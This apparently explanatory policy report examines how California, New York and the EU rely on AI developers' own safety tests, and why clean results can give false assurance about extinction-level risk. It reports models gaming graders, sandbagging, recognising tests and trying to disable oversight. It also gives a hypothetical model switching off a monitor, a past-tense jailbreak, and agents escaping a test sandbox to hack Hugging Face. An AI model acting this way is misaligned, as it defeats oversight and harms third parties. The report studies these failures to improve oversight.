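# Regulators' reliance on AI companies' own safety tests and the risk of false assurance about extinction

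## Why governments depend on developers' own safety tests

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) test their systems for danger, usually before release, and publish some of the results. Governments draw on these results when they decide whether a new system calls for a rule, a warning or no action. These systems are general-purpose models, which learn from very large amounts of data and can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The developers are the companies that train the most capable of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

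Most of the evidence about how dangerous such a model is comes from company-run testing, meaning tests that the developer designs, runs or pays for, and whose results it interprets. Even when this evidence is honest and useful, it can give a government false assurance, meaning more confidence in safety than the evidence supports. The stakes are high because some researchers think a sufficiently capable AI system could kill everyone or permanently remove humanity's control of its future, a possibility called "extinction-level risk".

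### What a safety team tests

A safety team is the developer's own staff who test its systems for danger and design safeguards. They examine what a system can do, how it tends to behave, and whether its safeguards work.

A capability evaluation checks whether a system can do something dangerous. The usual example is biology. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the AI evaluation nonprofit METR describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "uplift trials", which measure how much access to the model helps novices. Typically one group works on a task with the model and another without it, and the uplift is the difference in their performance.

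An alignment evaluation checks whether a system tends to act against the intentions of its developer or users. A tester might give a model a programming task that it cannot complete honestly, along with access to the file that grades its work. If the model edits that file, it has shown this tendency, regardless of how good its code is.

Safeguard tests check a model's protections, such as training that makes it refuse certain requests. For these tests, the safety team often uses a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, cites research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense got around a model's safety training.

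The importance of each safety test depends on how capable the model is. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, it hardly matters whether users can easily get around its refusals. Once it can help, the developer has to show that the safeguards work or that the model will not use the ability to cause catastrophic harm. Both are harder to show than that the model lacks the ability.

### The three documents

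Officials mostly learn about developers' safety tests from the developers' own documents. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a particular model. A safety framework is a developer's published policy, covering all its advanced models, on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such policies. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra protection, and eight gave conditions for halting development. One threshold in Anthropic's policy at the time was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

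*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and it has to state its objective, its argument, its evidence and the conditions under which the argument holds. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the developer has to show that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. A safety case is more ambitious than a safety framework because it must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. A developer can follow its framework fully and still have set the thresholds in the wrong place. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases, and critics there have long complained that they give false assurance because a good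 one is very hard to write or review. There is little empirical evidence either way, although Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective.

### Why officials lean on this evidence

The most obvious reason is that developers have the models. Industry now produces over 90 per cent of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the most capable are also the least transparent. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, and some are never released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises the worst case, in which a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

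Computing power is the most quoted measure of the imbalance. In a May 2026 opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway wrote that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of global AI computing power and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The computing figure appears to come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, for which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 machines. They found that companies' share of total performance in the dataset rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20 per cent. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, though they believe the overall distribution is broadly representative.

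"Companies" in that figure also includes firms other than AI developers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together hold probably under 4 million of about 16 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on one of Nvidia's chips. The specialist developers therefore hold perhaps a quarter of the hardware at most, and cloud companies own much of the rest.

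A shortage of chips may only partly explain why governments depend on company tests. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists computing power among seven advantages that AI companies have over outsiders, since both red-teaming and retraining a model use a lot of it. Retraining looks like the much bigger obstacle. In 2026 the think tank IFP estimated the cost of a well-equipped American government testing centre, and budgeted computing at only 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads. A government that cannot afford to build a rival model may still be able to afford to test a company's model, if it has access and skilled staff.

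AI specialists are scarce too. Hatheway's doctoral figure matches research presented in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, in which the share of computer science PhD graduates specialising in AI at North American universities who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. The figure therefore no longer describes "today". *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has better data, linking publications to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. It found that 68 per cent worked in industry by 2019, up from 48 per cent in 2001. However, it counts everyone employed outside higher education as industry, so the figure doesn't show how many work for the handful of developers.

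Pay helps explain why AI researchers move to industry. The top 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, compared with $392,000 for the top 1 per cent in academia. IFP assumes a typical salary of $195,200 for a technical specialist at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body. Comparing that typical salary with the pay of industry's top earners exaggerates the gap, but those earners are among the people an agency would most want to hire.

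Agencies also have to hire while AI systems keep changing. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while major legislation takes years. CAISI had about $15 million in funding for 2026. IFP, which is campaigning for a larger budget, estimates that CAISI's government-assigned tasks would cost $84 million a year. IFP also reports that the federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model capable of autonomous large-scale cyberattacks, weeks after its release.

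More disclosure would help with some of this. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose that developers report test results, incidents and safeguards to government. They add that the recipients would need to develop technical competence, secure handling of information, legal authority and independence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more pessimistic about competence. It argues that regulators mostly have what sociologists call interactional expertise, meaning they can discuss AI systems credibly with developers but could not build them. This expertise becomes less adequate as the systems grow more capable, and fuller reports do not make up for the shortfall.

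Governments can still reasonably rely on developers' tests if they read them sceptically, because they would know less if they ignored them. The people who built a model usually know best where to look for problems. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that developers are better placed to assess their systems than the businesses that use them.

### The evidence dilemma

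The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes officials as facing an "evidence dilemma" because AI develops quickly while evidence about new risks emerges slowly. If they act on thin evidence, their rules may be ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the public may be exposed to the risk in the meantime.

Rules that governments adopt early can become outdated. Some governments decide which models need closer attention by how much computation went into training them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by spending more computation each time it answers a question, so a threshold based only on training may miss models that need that attention. But if governments wait for complete proof of harm before acting, a harmful model may already be in use.

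Company tests are attractive here because they provide evidence before anyone gets hurt, and they may be the only evidence about an unreleased model. They ease the dilemma only to the extent that they predict what happens outside the laboratory. The same assessment describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably indicate usefulness or risk in the real world. An official can therefore have many test results and still have little evidence about a model's real-world risk.

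### Reliance, deference and capture

A developer might report that its new model gives novices no real help in making a dangerous virus. An official who reads the tests, asks what they covered and then decides that the model needs no further restriction is relying on the company for evidence, but the government still makes the decision. Under deference, the government leaves the decision to the company too, and the model is released because the developer judged the risk acceptable. Much current practice looks more like deference, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established mechanism for checking developers' decisions about acceptable risk before release.

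A captured regulator serves the company's interest, so it would clear an AI model because that suits the company, whatever the tests showed. Relying on companies for information can move a regulator toward capture even without bribes or lies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the expertise companies offer regulators is entangled with self-interest, and cites economic research that treats information from biased advisers as a channel of influence in its own right. An agency that hears about a technology mainly from those who sell it may come to share their view of which worries are reasonable.

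Dependence alone does not prove capture, though, since any testing body has to talk to the companies whose models it tests. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes CAISI, which is part of NIST, as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and research on advanced AI. Hatheway takes the phrase as a sign that the centre is not an independent evaluator, but that seems too quick. How CAISI handles a result that a company dislikes would be a better indication of its independence.

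### Three ways reliance can go wrong

The simplest failure is a false report. A company might misstate its results, or its safety team could report in good faith that a system lacks an ability it has. Experiments have shown models performing worse in tests than in other settings, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

A true report can also mislead readers who infer too much from it. In the virus example, readers could easily take "these novices, with this version of the model and this much time, gained no measurable help" to mean "the model is safe". Researchers call a result "clean" when it shows no sign of the danger they tested for, but it applies only to the particular tests they ran. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that finding no risks through red-teaming does not mean the risks are low, because flaws often escape detection, particularly when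 testers have limited access or resources.

The hardest failure to notice occurs when a report is true and officials read it correctly. They correctly conclude that the model is no help with viruses, then stop asking about dangers that nobody tested. In METR's comparison of the twelve company policies, most list biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks as covered dangers. Only three, those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, name misalignment or loss of control as a category, although several others cover related abilities such as automating AI research. Some writers argue that reassurance about familiar dangers makes officials more willing to permit a system that is dangerous in some other way, an effect known as lulling.

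Each failure needs a different remedy. Audits and penalties can deter a company from misreporting, but they do not stop an official from reading too much into an accurate system card. Training officials to read test results more carefully will not reveal a danger that is missing from the results.

### Why extinction-level risk is different

Regulators of ordinary products can accept imperfect tests because accidents reveal what the tests missed. When a car that passed its crash tests kills people, investigators find the fault, the maker recalls the car and the test improves. Buhl and colleagues likewise trace the spread of safety cases to industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which led people to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough.

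If a failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to investigate it. If it permanently removed human control, survivors might understand exactly what had gone wrong but be unable to do anything about it. Either way, nobody could use the failure to improve later tests. Most company policies also aim at a far lower threshold of harm. Following usage in the field, Buhl and colleagues count harm as catastrophic if it is on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which a society can survive and study.

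The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "loss of control" as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

Smaller failures can still be informative. Kolt and colleagues want developers to report near misses as well as actual harms, partly because the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, records only tangible harm from systems already in use. Whether near misses would give enough warning depends on whether an extinction-level failure would resemble the smaller ones before it, which nobody can confirm by waiting for one to happen.

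## How company test results enter regulatory decisions

California, New York and the European Union do not require official approval before a developer releases an advanced general-purpose model. The developer tests the model, judges whether the results are good enough, and publishes or submits documents about them. The laws differ mainly in how much evidence those documents contain, when officials receive it, and what officials can do in response.

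### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" developers and have stricter duties.

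California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what protections it then applies, and how it uses outside testers. A court can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, but the developer chooses the thresholds, so California is largely enforcing rules that the companies wrote themselves.

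The developer must also publish a transparency report before or at release. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. Because the report can come out with the model, state officials may first see the test results on release day, along with the public. Developers below the revenue threshold must list details such as the model's languages and intended uses, but they don't have to report test results.

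California law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The office must keep the summaries confidential. It must also review reports of safety incidents, but the law does not require it to review the summaries.

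Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers theft of a model, tampering with it or loss of control over it, but only if someone dies or is hurt. It also covers harm caused when a catastrophic risk materializes. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts too if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

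"Catastrophic" here means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model evading its developer's control is one of the listed causes, so the law covers extinction-level risk, but it treats that risk no differently from an accident that kills 51 people. California's legislators had heard about this larger risk. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's paper for a May 2025 hearing, called the risks of these models "speculative and remote" for the moment but potentially "catastrophic or even existential".

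Under SB 53, officials act mainly through the Attorney General, who can sue a company for failing to provide a required document, failing to report an incident, violating its own framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement. The law excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company probably breaks no law if it honestly reports a clean result from a test that missed the danger. SB 53 does not give any official the power to test a model or delay its release.

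Officials can also hear directly from a company's safety team. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. Such reports could reveal results that a company would prefer not to disclose, but only if an employee recognises the danger and is willing to report it.

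### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, he commissioned experts to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which bases its principles on "an ethos of 'trust but verify'". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies are trusted to design their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it because they hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

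The approach also addresses the evidence dilemma, since SB 53 is meant to make companies produce evidence now so that later rules can be better. This plan is sensible if the evidence is informative and there is time to use it.

SB 53 provides for little verification of companies' claims beyond incident reports, whistleblowers and the threat of a fine for lying, although Singer and colleagues describe the "trust but verify" approach as empowering government to verify industry's claims. The law firm ZwillGen lists what SB 53 left out of SB 1047, including safety procedures before training, yearly third-party audits, and the ability to shut a model down completely. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, predicted in February 2026 that audit provisions could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump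 Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

Singer and colleagues call the law "a critical first step." They say California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, a way to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over designing its own successors.

They also stress seemingly administrative choices, such as how detailed a company's framework must be and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. The level of detail may matter most, because the state can only punish a company for breaking its framework if the framework makes specific commitments. A promise to "test appropriately before deployment", for example, would be almost impossible to violate.

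The Carnegie report's contributors also illustrate how regulators and AI companies draw on the same small group of people. One member of the report's writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

A harder problem is that companies' safety claims may be impossible to verify. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* notes that the California report documents AI systems engaging in "strategic deception", including attempts to deactivate oversight. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test and reported the score correctly, but a deceptive model could have produced a misleading score.

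California's government has since moved to strengthen the "verify" half. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to get an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026). In November he published recommendations that go much further. The state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and gain the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law, and the legislature does not return until 7 December (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

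### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, so a company could send both states the same documents.

The bigger difference between New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 is who receives companies' risk summaries. The RAISE Act creates a dedicated office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that this office can issue regulations, including additional reporting requirements. If it finds companies' summaries too vague, it can ask for more without a new law. It can also share summaries of internal-use risk with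 other state agencies, including the Attorney General. SB 53's list of reports that California officials may pass on includes incident and whistleblower reports, but not those summaries.

New York's original RAISE Act bill would have let the Attorney General read developers' unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state dropped that provision to align with California, and in the final version a new office receives developers' safety reports instead.

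### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Most of the practical detail is in a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

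The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, leaves the main testing and the release decision to the developer. The developer defines levels of risk, tests the model against them and adds a safety margin, which must allow for capabilities the tests fail to reveal. The Code permits release only if the developer itself determines that the risk is acceptable.

Independent external evaluators must normally test the model as well. The Code allows two exceptions, one for a model at least as safe as a model already assessed, and another for a developer that looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. A developer must justify using either exception to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The second exception is questionable because it makes a release easier when the Office has only the company's evidence.

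The company submits its evidence to the AI Office in a model report, which is much more detailed than anything California receives. Like a safety case, the report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more. The samples can help explain a low score. If a model scored 10 per cent on a set of virology questions, an official could see whether it answered them wrongly or refused to answer.

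The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the Office can accept it up to 15 business days later if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith. In that case, the developer sends an interim report straight away, which has to include the justification for release but doesn't have to include the evaluation results or the external evaluators' reports. The Office may therefore have the company's argument that the model is safe, without the supporting evidence, for up to about three weeks after release.

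Once it has the evidence, the AI Office can do far more than its American counterparts. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) summarises the powers that became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documentation (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). Those measures can include recalling a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

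Using these powers requires enough staff. When the Code's safety chapter was finished in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments in frontier AI and assessing how they affected the Office's work.

Martino Lena raises a different problem, which more staff would not solve. She argues that the Office is enforcing definitions set largely by the companies, because the Code lets each developer decide what counts as relevant and how to describe it. Her example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained to refuse dangerous requests. When Astra refused during a test of its abilities, OpenAI made the cautious choice to count the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Another company could count refusals as failures and report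 a less capable model, and nothing would require it to present this as a judgement call.

The table sets the three systems side by side.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Who tests | Developer | Developer | Developer, normally with an external evaluator |
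| Evidence at release | Public summary of results | Public summary of results | Report with all relevant results and samples, possibly 15 business days late |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Internal use | Summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Summary every three months | Framework and lighter tests, but no model report until the model goes on the market |
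| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What officials can do | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | Write reporting rules; seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Demand documents, test the model, request changes or a recall |

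### One model, two jurisdictions

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue starts training a model called Heron in January, using three times the computing power that triggers SB 53. The company has signed the EU Code and plans to sell Heron in California and Europe.

During training, California's officials can read the company's published framework but receive no information about Heron itself. In the EU, the company must notify the Commission that Heron exceeds the computing threshold, and the AI Office receives the company's unredacted framework. The company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance and keeps the results internal. A worried EU official could start asking questions at this stage, but would have only the company's plans to work from.

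In May the company's engineers begin using Heron to write code and run experiments. The safety team finds that Heron gives novices no measurable help with dangerous viruses. It also finds that Heron occasionally switches off a monitoring tool to finish a task faster.

In California, the finding about the monitoring tool could reach the Office of Emergency Services in the company's next summary of internal-use risk, which might be three months away. It would arrive sooner if it counted as a critical safety incident, which requires that Heron used deception and that the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company makes the first judgement on both. If the company reported it, the office could alert the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it couldn't order the company to stop using Heron. The AI Office would probably not hear about it yet, because switching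 off a monitoring tool has not caused the kind of harm that the Code lists as a serious incident.

The company retrains Heron in July, and the behaviour no longer appears in its tests. An external evaluator spends some time with the model and also finds nothing alarming. The company decides that the risk is acceptable. No official takes part in this decision, which is the most important one about Heron so far.

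When Heron goes on sale in September, California's officials see a summary of the test results for the first time, in a system card. The Attorney General could sue if the card were misleading or if the company had ignored its own framework, but would need evidence from outside the card. In Brussels, the AI Office receives the justification at once and perhaps the full results three weeks later. It could then ask for more samples, test Heron itself, or seek to restrict or recall it. The Office has the external evaluator's report as well as the company's own results, so this is the first time an official has both independent evidence and the power to act on it, but the public has already been using Heron for weeks.

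More evidence comes from outside the company after release. Users complain, journalists investigate, and the Code requires the company to give independent evaluators free access, including to a version of Heron with the fewest safeguards. The company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. If the monitoring problem came back, one of these evaluators might be the first outsider to notice it.

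### Whether reliance mostly means doing nothing

In Heron's case, officials relied on the company's tests without making a decision, which is typical of a system without prior approval. Under an approval system, such as the one for new medicines, an official has to sign a decision and give reasons, which show how much weight the company's evidence carried. The AI Act contains a milder version for products it classes as high-risk. According to the California Assembly's background paper, these products need a conformity assessment before they can go on the market, in some cases involving an outside body. General-purpose models like Heron need no such assessment.

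When officials do nothing, it is hard to tell what they relied on. One official may have read Heron's test results closely and found them convincing, while another never opened the file. In both cases Heron stays on the market, and there is no record of why. If Heron later turned out to be dangerous, an inquiry might find that nobody in government had judged it safe.

California relied on AI companies quite actively when it wrote SB 53. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already established safety frameworks as industry practice, and the legislature made that practice compulsory. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also consult industry, among others, and recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of which models and developers it covers. If companies' reports make the risks look manageable, the state could relax a rule or never write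 one.

Company evidence can also prompt officials to act. A worrying model report could lead the EU's AI Office to test the model itself, and New York's new office could demand better summaries when companies submit weak ones. When a company releases an individual model, though, silence from officials has the same effect as approval.

### When testing at release is too late

Testing AI models before release is popular. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes a California legislator who sees growing agreement on it among lawmakers, and cites a survey in which about three in four Californians wanted the government to require tests of advanced models. The strongest objection is that some dangers would arise before a model is released.

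Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that proposals to test AI systems before release treat AI like a car. A faulty brake line doesn't threaten the public until the car is on the road, so it makes sense to inspect the car before it leaves the factory. But an advanced AI system runs on computers while its developer is still building it, and it might copy itself over the internet, exploit a weakness in its hardware, or manipulate an employee into helping it. Inspection before release prevents harm by keeping a product away from the world until it passes, so it fails if the system can reach the world without permission.

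Korzekwa accepts that product-style rules could be useful as part of a broader approach. They are more useful against some dangers than others. A novice who wants help making a virus usually has to wait until a model is public, so a test at release comes in time unless someone steals the model first. A model that escapes human control needs only the computers it already runs on, so it could escape before that test. The objection is therefore strongest for loss of control, the kind of failure most likely to be permanent.

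In 2023 this argument was mostly theoretical. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a supposedly isolated testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the two models involved had not been released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The damage was far from catastrophic, but the break-in happened during a safety test, before OpenAI had any duty to publish a transparency report on the unreleased model.

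SB 53 partly covers what happens inside the company. The framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight, and the Office of Emergency Services receives the company's summaries. But the law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. No reports suggest that the Hugging Face attack killed or injured anyone, so it probably did not qualify. New York has a shorter reporting deadline, but its definition is much the same, so the deadline probably would not have applied to the attack either.

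Newsom's executive order in September asked experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents like this one to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). In August, OpenAI had called for SB 53 to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports.

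The EU Code is stronger on incidents than on routine reporting. It requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt, and this duty lasts throughout a model's life. But developers must give the AI Office a model report only when they put a model on the market. If a company kept its most capable model for its own researchers, the Office might learn about it only from the six-month plans in another model's report. It is also unclear how far the incident duty extends to a model that never goes on sale in Europe, since the Act's obligations apply to developers of models on the EU market.

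California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, eventually used older laws to respond to the Hugging Face attack. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

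California's complaint says that OpenAI lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI gave that number to the Attorney General's office, so the state has had to rely on the company's own count even while suing it over its testing. Attorney General Bonta also alleges that the full extent of the company's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency", as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

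## What a clean test result can and cannot show about extinction-level risk

A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the same model might succeed with better tools, more attempts or different instructions. Tests therefore set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that more thorough testing cannot remove this limit. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI.

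In CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of how well models find and exploit software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of one common type of flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Nobody had retrained the model, so it already had this ability during the first test.

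*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what must be true before a clean result supports a claim of safety. Suppose a company reports that its model cannot help anyone make a dangerous virus. Its testers must have thought of every way the model could help. The test tasks must require skills essential to making such a virus, or a model could fail them all and still help someone make one. The testers must also have drawn out the model's full abilities.

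These assumptions are easier to defend for misuse than for a system acting on its own. To rule out misuse, testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous help from the model. They can gain an advantage by testing a version that never refuses, or by retraining the model on the dangerous task. If a system might act against its developer, testers have to find everything it could do by itself, including things no human would think of. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to halt development when the justification is inadequate.

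### Which of these limits still hold in 2026

The GPT-4 Turbo result is probably the most outdated. Barnett and Thiergart thought testers might find it easier to draw out a model's abilities once developers trained models to carry out long tasks with tools, and such training is now common. But testers can still underestimate a model in other ways, for example by counting its refusals as failures.

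A clean test result does not set an upper bound on a model's abilities, because a model that fails with one method might succeed with another. The EU's Code of Practice implicitly allows for this by requiring a safety margin for abilities that tests do not reveal, but nobody has a principled way to decide how large that margin should be.

Forecasting dangerous abilities also has limits. Developers look for "precursor" abilities, milder skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Testing for precursors gives warning only if they do appear first, and if the gap is long enough for a scheduled test to fall inside it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both abilities could appear together if one underlying improvement produced them. More frequent testing would help if the gap were short, but not if both abilities appeared at once.

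For extinction-level risk, the most serious limit of a clean test result is that it may not show whether a model is aligned. Testers can put a model in a "honeypot", a situation where it could apparently do harm unnoticed. Harmful behaviour there reveals a problem, but good behaviour may mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. Researchers have measured such recognition in real models. Barnett and Thiergart also share Korzekwa's worry that a powerful model could cause a catastrophe before its release, and the Hugging Face attack showed on a small scale how that might begin.

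Barnett and Thiergart apply these limits only to tests that infer a model's abilities from its behaviour, which include uplift trials, honeypots and red-teaming. A reliable way to read those abilities from the model's internal workings would avoid these limits.

### How far a clean result should move an official

Evidence can be useful without proving anything. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how useful a clean result is. It needs three numbers:

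- p is the chance, before testing, that the system is dangerous;
- d is the detection probability, the chance that the tests would flag a dangerous system;
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the tests would flag a safe system.

After a clean result, the chance that the system is dangerous is:

P(dangerous | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator represents dangerous systems that pass the tests, and the denominator represents all systems that pass. "Dangerous" here means that a system could cause a catastrophe. A system is much more likely to be dangerous in this sense than to actually cause a catastrophe.

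If 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, p is 0.10. With a false-alarm rate of 0.10 as well, 810 of the 900 safe systems pass. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Detection probability (d) | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Chance that a system that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 810 | 10% |

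A clean result from good tests lowers the probability that a system is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. If the tests catch only half of the dangerous systems, a clean result lowers that probability by less than half. In the last row, the tests flag dangerous and safe systems equally often, so a clean result doesn't change the probability at all. A clean result would even raise it if dangerous systems passed more often than safe ones, which could happen if they recognise the tests.

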